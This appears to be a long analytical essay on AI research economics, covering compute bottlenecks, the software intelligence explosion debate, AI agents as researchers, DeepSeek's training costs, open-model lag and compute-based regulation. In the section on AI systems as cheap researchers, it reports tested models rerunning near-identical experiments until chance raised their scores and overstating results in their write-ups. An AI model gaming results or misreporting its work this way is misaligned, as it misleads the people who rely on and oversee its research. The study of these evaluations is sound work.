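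With that value, a one-off 2.7-fold rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms 2.7 times more efficient than they would have been. That is about 11 months of progress if efficiency triples each year. In the simplest version of the equation, where φ is zero and λ is one, research runs at 2.7 times its normal pace at first but at only about 1.3 times after a year. It would stay at the higher pace only if experiments kept getting cheaper.

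### How much labs spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. If everything except the final runs became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost less than $1 billion.

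The estimate is rough. It relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $1 billion for research compute, spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI took this to mean two years and $2 billion. The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Combining the low ends of its ranges for chips, days and rental price gives about $130 million, and combining the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, which is still only a quarter of the total.

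Denain and Wu found a similar pattern in the IPO filings of two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run.

The split may also have changed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

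### Whether researchers' work can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure the elasticity at AI labs. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes, whereas little change in the mix would suggest that labs need both.

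The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose 10% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 28% more compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

They then tried a version in which labs need experiments close in size to their largest models. This version replaces total experiment compute with the number of such experiments a lab can run, which is its experiment compute divided by the compute in its training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment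 became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as each FLOP got cheaper.

In the near-frontier version, better algorithms make the experiments and the final model more efficient by the same factor, so a lab that keeps using all its compute can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Experiments that need little compute speed up research a lot under one set of assumptions and hardly at all under the other, and Whitfill and Wu could not tell which set was right.

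The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they relied on a 2024 news report about OpenAI and assumed that it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs. If the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year, the elasticity would not be affected. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant.

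The baseline estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the new result as qualitatively similar, but it is below one instead of above it, although it is too close to one to rule out a true value on either side.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

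### The case for a runaway improvement of software

The elasticity matters most to people who think AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen once AI can do every research job at a lab. They expect that the lab could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers would improve AI software, the better software would do more research, and progress could keep accelerating without new chips. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

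Progress accelerates if each round of improvement adds more research than the next round needs. To estimate whether it does, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They took the efficiency of both training and running models to double about every six months, which they thought was probably faster than the growth in research effort. If so, progress would accelerate.

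This comparison probably makes the feedback look stronger than it is. The labs' experiment compute grew along with their staff, so some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to people may have come from compute, which stays fixed in their scenario. Whitfill and Wu worked out how much this matters:

- If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates when the return to research is above one.
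- If it is exactly one, the return has to be higher. With a compute exponent of 0.43, it has to be above 1.75.
- If it is below one, progress accelerates only if φ is above one, which means that improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without any growth in their numbers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Eth and Davidson knew that a fixed stock of chips would limit the number of experiments and that training each new generation of AI could take months. They thought both obstacles would slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because better algorithms had made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

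### The bottleneck objection and Davidson's replies

Sceptics at Epoch AI responded by citing the elasticity of about 0.7 estimated for manufacturing. If the same elasticity applies to AI research, there is a limit to how much even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed it up. Davidson calculated that limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, giving compute and researchers equal weight.

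| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace with unlimited researchers and today's compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If these applied to AI research, nearly all of them would imply that an explosion ends early, but Davidson gave several reasons to expect a higher figure for AI research.

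He began with the quality of the estimates. Economists find the elasticity hard to measure even in ordinary industries, because many other things change at the same time. This makes the figure less certain, but it is not a reason to think the figure is too low.

The elasticity estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers doesn't have enough machines for them, but over the years its managers can reorganise the work. In the long run, an elasticity of one fits the economy fairly well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That depends on how much of it they could plan without running experiments, which is what the two sides disagree about.

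Davidson is also wary of extrapolating from a small range. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas research labour would grow by several orders of magnitude in an explosion. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. But the true bottleneck could as easily be tighter as looser than the formula implies.

The economists' data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. This suggests that talent matters a lot, although it is based on only eight people's guesses.

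Davidson's next reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. Labs need compute to run experiments, so if AI researchers make algorithms twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability, even with a fixed number of chips.

A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replied, as he had to Josephson, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. A commenter pointed out that near-frontier experiments need not have become scarcer within each company. A lab that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of full scale with half its training compute. Davidson suspected that final runs had grown faster than labs'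 total compute, but he was not confident. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had enough money left in 2024 for about 900 experiments, each costing 1% as much as all its final runs combined, so near-frontier experiments were not obviously scarce there.

Davidson also thinks the ceilings in the table are too low, and that a maximum below ten times today's pace is implausible. He bases this on asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help. They had many ideas, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, running smaller ones and speeding up every piece of software. His conclusion is still a judgement about the point in dispute, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

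His last reply is that the formula assumes a single bottleneck can hold back all research, when there may be several separate routes to better AI. A compute shortage would then stop progress only if it blocked every route. If one route needs a lot of compute, researchers can take another, such as improving the training data or the software that lets a model use tools.

#### What the growth of compute shows

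One commenter noted that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter argued, compute would by now be so plentiful relative to researchers that labs would spend a shrinking share of their money on it, but they don't. Davidson found this persuasive and agreed that it counts against a low elasticity of substitution between researchers and raw compute. The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

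The same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress, and that it would be an odd coincidence if better researchers helped a great deal up to the level of today's staff but hardly at all beyond it. Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but didn't consider it decisive because researchers at real labs complain that they are short of compute.

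Another commenter argued that researchers learn which ideas are promising partly from the results of experiments, and that this judgement goes out of date as the field moves on. AI researchers would therefore need a steady supply of new experiments to stay good at their jobs. Davidson replied that copies of an AI can share what they learn. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, an AI could learn from all of them, while one person might see ten.

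Davidson settled on an elasticity between 0.83 and one. He thought the choice within this range made little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but his formula suggests it matters sooner. With 1,000 times as much labour, the pace is 32 times today's if the elasticity is one but only 10 times if it is 0.83. With 100,000 times as much, the figures are 316 and 20. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

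### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the argument over elasticities by measuring the feedback more directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

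Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than one from February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The effect on research is also smaller if compute stays the same. With a compute exponent of 0.43, staff who are four times as productive would make research only 2.2 times as fast, a gain of about 5% per point.

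The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With Epoch AI's more recent estimate of tenfold a year and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% that the staff's own reports imply. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on which measurement of algorithmic progress is right. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point is growing. Tadepalli's model can't settle the matter because it leaves out experiment compute.

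Scale-dependent innovations could also slow an explosion, as Josephson argued. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found so many of these innovations because their compute was growing, which gave them a reason to look for them and a way to test them. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do.

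### AI systems as cheap researchers

All of these models assume that AI researchers can substitute for human ones. Recent tests suggest that they can in some research jobs but not in others.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In its earlier results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI developers' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization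 problem, but often failed at complex debugging. Making experiments run faster is largely optimization, so AI is already a cheap replacement for some of engineers' time.

AI models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could invent a better way to train a model after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, about $8,000 of compute at October's rental price for an H100. Owen and Bye compared the results with a human-invented method published too recently for either model to have seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

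Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. A lab would have to pay people to check such work, so AI researchers cost more than their running costs suggest. Cheap experiments also make it easier for any researcher to run the same test many times and mistake luck for progress.

Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training did better but still did not match it, so part of their difficulty was carrying out an idea they already had.

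Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an AI agent six days to answer each one, with $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

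They had also spent less than half of their budget for running the model, which suggests that they lacked judgement more than resources. Cheaper experiments would probably have helped them little. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but Kirgis and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI agents reached a similar limit in the contest to train a small language model quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that human contributors' time costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares the agents to pickers who quickly take the fruit within easy reach. Some human contributions, such as the Muon update rule, were much harder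 to find.

Nevertheless, AI may already be speeding up research inside the labs. METR examined Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

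A doubling in the pace of research is also too small to settle the argument over bottlenecks. If compute had stayed the same and its exponent is 0.43, that doubling would take 3.4 times as much research labour if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is one, and 4 times as much if it is 0.71. Nobody can measure research labour accurately enough to tell these apart. The difference would become clear only after a much larger increase in pace.

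AI systems that do research also use compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The more chips a lab uses to run these systems, the fewer it has for experiments.

If AI makes research labour abundant, cheap experiments could become more valuable. With an elasticity of 0.71 and today's researchers, making experiments ten times cheaper speeds up research 2.1-fold. With 1,000 times as much research labour, the same saving would speed it up 7.6-fold, because the lab would then be short of experiments.

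## Who has gained from efficiency improvements

A method that makes experiments cheaper for one lab usually makes them cheaper for its competitors too, so it isn't obvious whether small developers catch up with the largest ones or fall further behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of this problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

### The access and performance effects

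Pilz and colleagues relate a model's performance to the money a developer spends on training it:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into FLOP and improves with cheaper chips, while f_a converts FLOP into performance and improves with better algorithms. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Either kind of improvement shifts the curve on a graph of performance against investment. The leftward shift is called the access effect, because the same performance costs less, and the upward shift is called the performance effect, because the same investment buys more performance.

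Suppose a frontier lab spends $1 billion on a training run, a mid-sized company spends $10 million and a university group spends $100,000. A new ability would cost $5 billion to train, so nobody has it. Then there is a series of improvements, each of which cuts the cost of training a given ability to a tenth of what it was.

| Tenfold gains so far | Cost of the ability | What the lab's run would have cost originally | The company's run | The university group's run |
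|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $500 million | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 5 | $50,000 | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

The lab gets the ability after one gain, the company after three and the university group after five. By the fifth gain, the lab is training models that would have cost a year of the world's economic output before the gains. It still has 100 times the company's budget and 10,000 times the group's, so it will also get the next ability first.

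The time it takes a smaller actor to catch up with the lab's earlier performance is

lag in years = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the company is two years behind and the group is four. If it improves 2.5-fold a year, they are five and ten years behind. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the lag without changing the ratio of budgets. The lag grows if the lab keeps raising its spending. With a tenfold gain each year, a lab that tripled its budget every year would extend its lead over a company with a constant budget by almost half a year annually.

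Pilz and colleagues list several conditions that change this pattern. Smaller actors can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. But in a contest such as algorithmic trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot. A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its AI into software they already use.

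Unlike the actors in the example, real ones also get improvements at different times and can use models they did not train. OpenAI published GPT-2's design and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, so competitors had to rediscover GPT-4's improvements or hire people who knew them. But companies also sell access to their models over the internet, and some publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A university group can therefore use an ability years before it could afford to train a model that has it.

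### Whether leading developers have a "secret sauce"

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the idea. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the difference between real models comes from compute and how much from methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted the equation

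log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers shared, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. Dividing either effect by 0.79 and raising ten to that power converts it to a saving in compute. The period effect for the latest period was 0.69, which gives 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Matching a given score took about 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024.

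The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Even within one company, the models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

These gains did little to advance the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

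| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the model | −1.3 |

At a fixed, modest score the pattern reversed. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the beginning. When small developers are included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better methods mostly fit existing abilities into smaller models that need less compute, while staying at the frontier takes more and more of it.

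The figure of nearly 5,000 is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has not published its own. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and days used to train GPT-4.5 imply between 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips ran at 40% of full speed. Compute would then have grown 160- to 720-fold, and its contribution to the log-odds would fall from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.3. That is still more than the 1.0 from shared progress and company methods combined.

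The estimate of shared progress is less certain. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first period and the second, with none after that. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain was only about twofold and was not statistically significant. The developer effects include the benefit of training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so a company can look very efficient because it has already trained the large model. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which provided much of the progress after 2024.

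Surprisingly, DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known for efficiency, scored lowest of the ten major developers, at only 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers. This could be because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's main model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute 18-fold.

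### What DeepSeek did with a small budget

DeepSeek released its language model V3 in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. Sanderson and colleagues point out that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than V3 and on some tests worse.

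A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model trained from V3 to reason through problems before answering. It matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on many tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the extra training at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000. Most of this went on the first stage, which used 512 chips for about eight days. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older chips, and the results made its researchers confident enough to try it on a model more than 20 times larger. So a fairly cheap experiment guided a larger one, although it needed a model that could already solve some problems.

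These figures are plausible, though many people doubted them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that DeepSeek's chips would have had to run at only 23% of full speed to finish in the reported time, which looks slow, if anything. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported number. V3's low cost is therefore consistent with the usual relationship between model size, data and compute.

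#### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's report says the figure covers only V3's final training, not earlier research or experiments on its design and data. It also excludes salaries and chip purchases. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. The servers included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs it.

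Only part of the $1.6 billion should be counted as V3's cost, because the servers last for years and the two companies also used them for trading, other research and answering users' questions. But a group with $6 million could not have repeated what DeepSeek did, because it would not have known which design to train. DeepSeek had a lot of compute for experiments. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had.

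#### How much was new

Two of V3's most important methods came from DeepSeek's earlier model, V2. One stores a compressed record of the text a model has already read, which saves memory. The other is DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design, in which V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. V3 added a better way to spread work evenly among the experts. DeepSeek was also the first to show that 8-bit arithmetic could work in training such a large model, and it wrote software that let chips calculate while they exchanged data.

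Dario Amodei, who runs the competing company Anthropic, described these as real engineering innovations but thought the saving was in line with the usual fall in costs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker than the best American models, so he expected a model like V3 to cost about an eighth as much as models from a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so he concluded that V3's cost was at best on the trend.

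Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since he was defending both his company's lead and American limits on chip exports to China. Epoch AI, which had no such stake, came to a similar view. It estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs and thought it had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024.

#### What followed

Investors panicked over R1's release. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day, wiping a record $600 billion off the company's value, TechSpot reported. Investors seem to have assumed that if good models needed fewer chips, AI companies would buy fewer. Amodei found this baffling, because efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training. OpenAI has since tripled its yearly compute budget.

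R1 also put pressure on prices. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of that difference came from OpenAI's larger profit margin rather than from R1 being more efficient.

In its next generation, DeepSeek used part of its improved efficiency to make a small model better, and still increased the compute for its best one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and a small one, Flash, with 13 billion active. The published sizes and amounts of data imply that Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, three times as much as V3. Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, less than V3, but matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning when given enough time to think.

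Both models use Muon, the update rule that first drew attention in the contest to train a small language model quickly. A cheap public experiment helped a company with thousands of chips. People with small budgets then benefited in turn, because DeepSeek published the weights. For instance, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports a month of AI-run biology research that cost $7,703, an amount a single academic could afford. About $4,000 went on rented chips and $3,300 on DeepSeek V4. The total excludes the project's warm-up period, and the low cost doesn't show that the research was good.

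### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its combined index. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking and other cyber abilities at six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a similar range, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

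These figures may make open models look better than they are, because their developers can tune them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer lag on the eight with secret questions.

| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
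| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The same analysis found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the later open Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that Anthropic's customers pay for.

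The lags are shorter than compute budgets alone would suggest. DeepSeek's V4 Pro used about a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Under the lag formula, a developer with a fifth of the compute would be more than eight months behind if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and almost 18 months behind if it improves threefold. DeepSeek estimates its own lag at three to six months, and it is comparing itself with models newer than GPT-5, which may have used more compute. Either efficiency is improving very quickly or developers who are behind are learning from those ahead.

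#### The dispute over distillation

Companies can learn from a leader by distilling its models, which means training their own models on the outputs. The technique is common, and DeepSeek's researchers also used it to pass R1's reasoning ability to V3. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

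Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is widespread, and that the ways of using American models' outputs are increasingly sophisticated. This could weaken the effect of American limits on chip sales. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has measured its contribution, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

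Several prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

If distillation explains much of the short lag between leading developers and their followers, the followers' efficiency depends on the leaders' spending. Copying spreads abilities quickly, but a small developer's success at it is poor evidence that the developer could reach AGI first.

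### Cheaper abilities and larger budgets

Users have gained even when they don't train models. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and beat it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price, which means the price fell roughly sixfold a year. Open-weight models have cut some prices further. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 90% less to use than GPT-5.2, although the typical leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper.

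While old abilities get cheaper, the leading developers spend far more on new ones. In November 2026 Fortune reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A US project on the scale of the Apollo programme would take more than three and a half years to spend that much today, and the sum is about 180 times what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission.

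However, Anthropic has only committed to spend this money over a number of years. The total is 13 times its revenue at the rate it earned in the third quarter of 2026, when it also made an operating loss. It can probably pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep lending it money, whereas a government could raise taxes.

#### Large budgets and many small tests

A frontier lab can now pay for both very large training runs and many cheap tests. In the earlier search-rate example, 2,000 groups ran a combined 200,000 tests a year at $10,000 each. If OpenAI spent a tenth of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on tests at that price, it could run 500,000, more than all the groups together.

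In the example, a rich state didn't have enough people to think of so many different ideas. But frontier labs have better researchers than most governments could hire, and AI systems that can write and run the experiments. They can also use the results that academics and open developers publish, while keeping many of their own secret. Mertens and colleagues conclude from the differences between companies that methods spread more slowly than people often assume.

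A few private firms now hold most of the advantage of running many experiments that use little compute to improve language models. But they don't make all the discoveries. Small groups found Muon, and Chinese companies with fewer chips have produced important methods. DeepSeek's chief executive, whom Sanderson and colleagues quote, said that money had never been the company's problem and that the problem was export bans on advanced chips.

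The firms' advantage is less clear in a search for a very different kind of algorithm. Most of their experiments are meant to improve products they already sell, and 500,000 tests of similar ideas might miss one that a physicist or neuroscientist would try. A lab could pay for a wider search, but it would still have to work out which ideas to try.

### If tens of thousands of actors could train AGI

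So far, a few companies have built the most capable models, and others have reached similar abilities several months later. A new kind of algorithm could change this if it needs as little compute as Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1*, because tens of thousands of actors could then train it.

He also expects the change to happen suddenly. He guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that looks unimpressive to one far better than people at almost everything. He says the forecast *AI 2027* implies millions of person-years for language models to make the same progress. If Byrnes is right, a small group might finish before a large company noticed that the approach worked. This guess and his hardware estimate both assume that intelligence has a fairly simple core, so they are likely to be right or wrong together.

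#### How the know-how might spread

Some people expect AGI to spread widely even without a sudden discovery. They argue that AI methods are usually simple once somebody has found them, and that thousands of engineers already know roughly which methods to try. For example, a developer could give an AI a lasting memory by having it summarise what it has done, letting it write notes and look them up later, or periodically training its experiences into its weights. Engineers who know these options don't yet have a working AGI, but they can copy one much faster after a leading developer shows that it is possible.

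Trained models and code can also leak, or their developers may publish them. People can distil a model from its outputs, read papers, hear rumours at conferences and hire a rival's staff. Tight security would slow the spread of knowledge through some of these routes. It would do less to stop followers from repeating old results on cheaper chips, which they can do without learning any secrets.

But chips may not keep getting cheaper for everyone. Rental prices rose in 2026, and a few large buyers could take most of the supply. If AGI needs a large cluster, high prices and short supply could keep most people from building it for years, even if they know how. Millions of people already own a gaming card, so they wouldn't face this barrier if AGI needs only one.

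#### Byrnes's doubts about rules for data centres

Byrnes thinks that knowing where the large data centres are and what they run would help governments only marginally. He expects the path to AGI to depend on researchers who test toy models and publish their papers and code online. He thinks rules against this are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time.

He thinks campaigns against large language models could even help those researchers, because people developing alternatives can present their work as a safer kind of AI. He says almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous research already describes it with words such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he thinks most of them are sincere. A government that restricted only large training runs might therefore push money and talent toward the approach it could least control.

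The numbers support part of his case. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose systemic risks. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would use about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 500 times less. Even ordinary progress lets increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²² FLOP three years later. DeepSeek's V4 Pro used just under 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, though later training may have pushed its total above the threshold.

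#### The case for compute-based rules

Pilz and colleagues accept that a dangerous ability becomes harder to contain as it gets cheaper to develop. They argue for overseeing large clusters because such abilities will probably appear first in the models of the companies that invest the most. Governments that require those companies to test their models and report the results would get a warning before other actors have the same ability. They could use that time to fix vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or restrict laboratory equipment.

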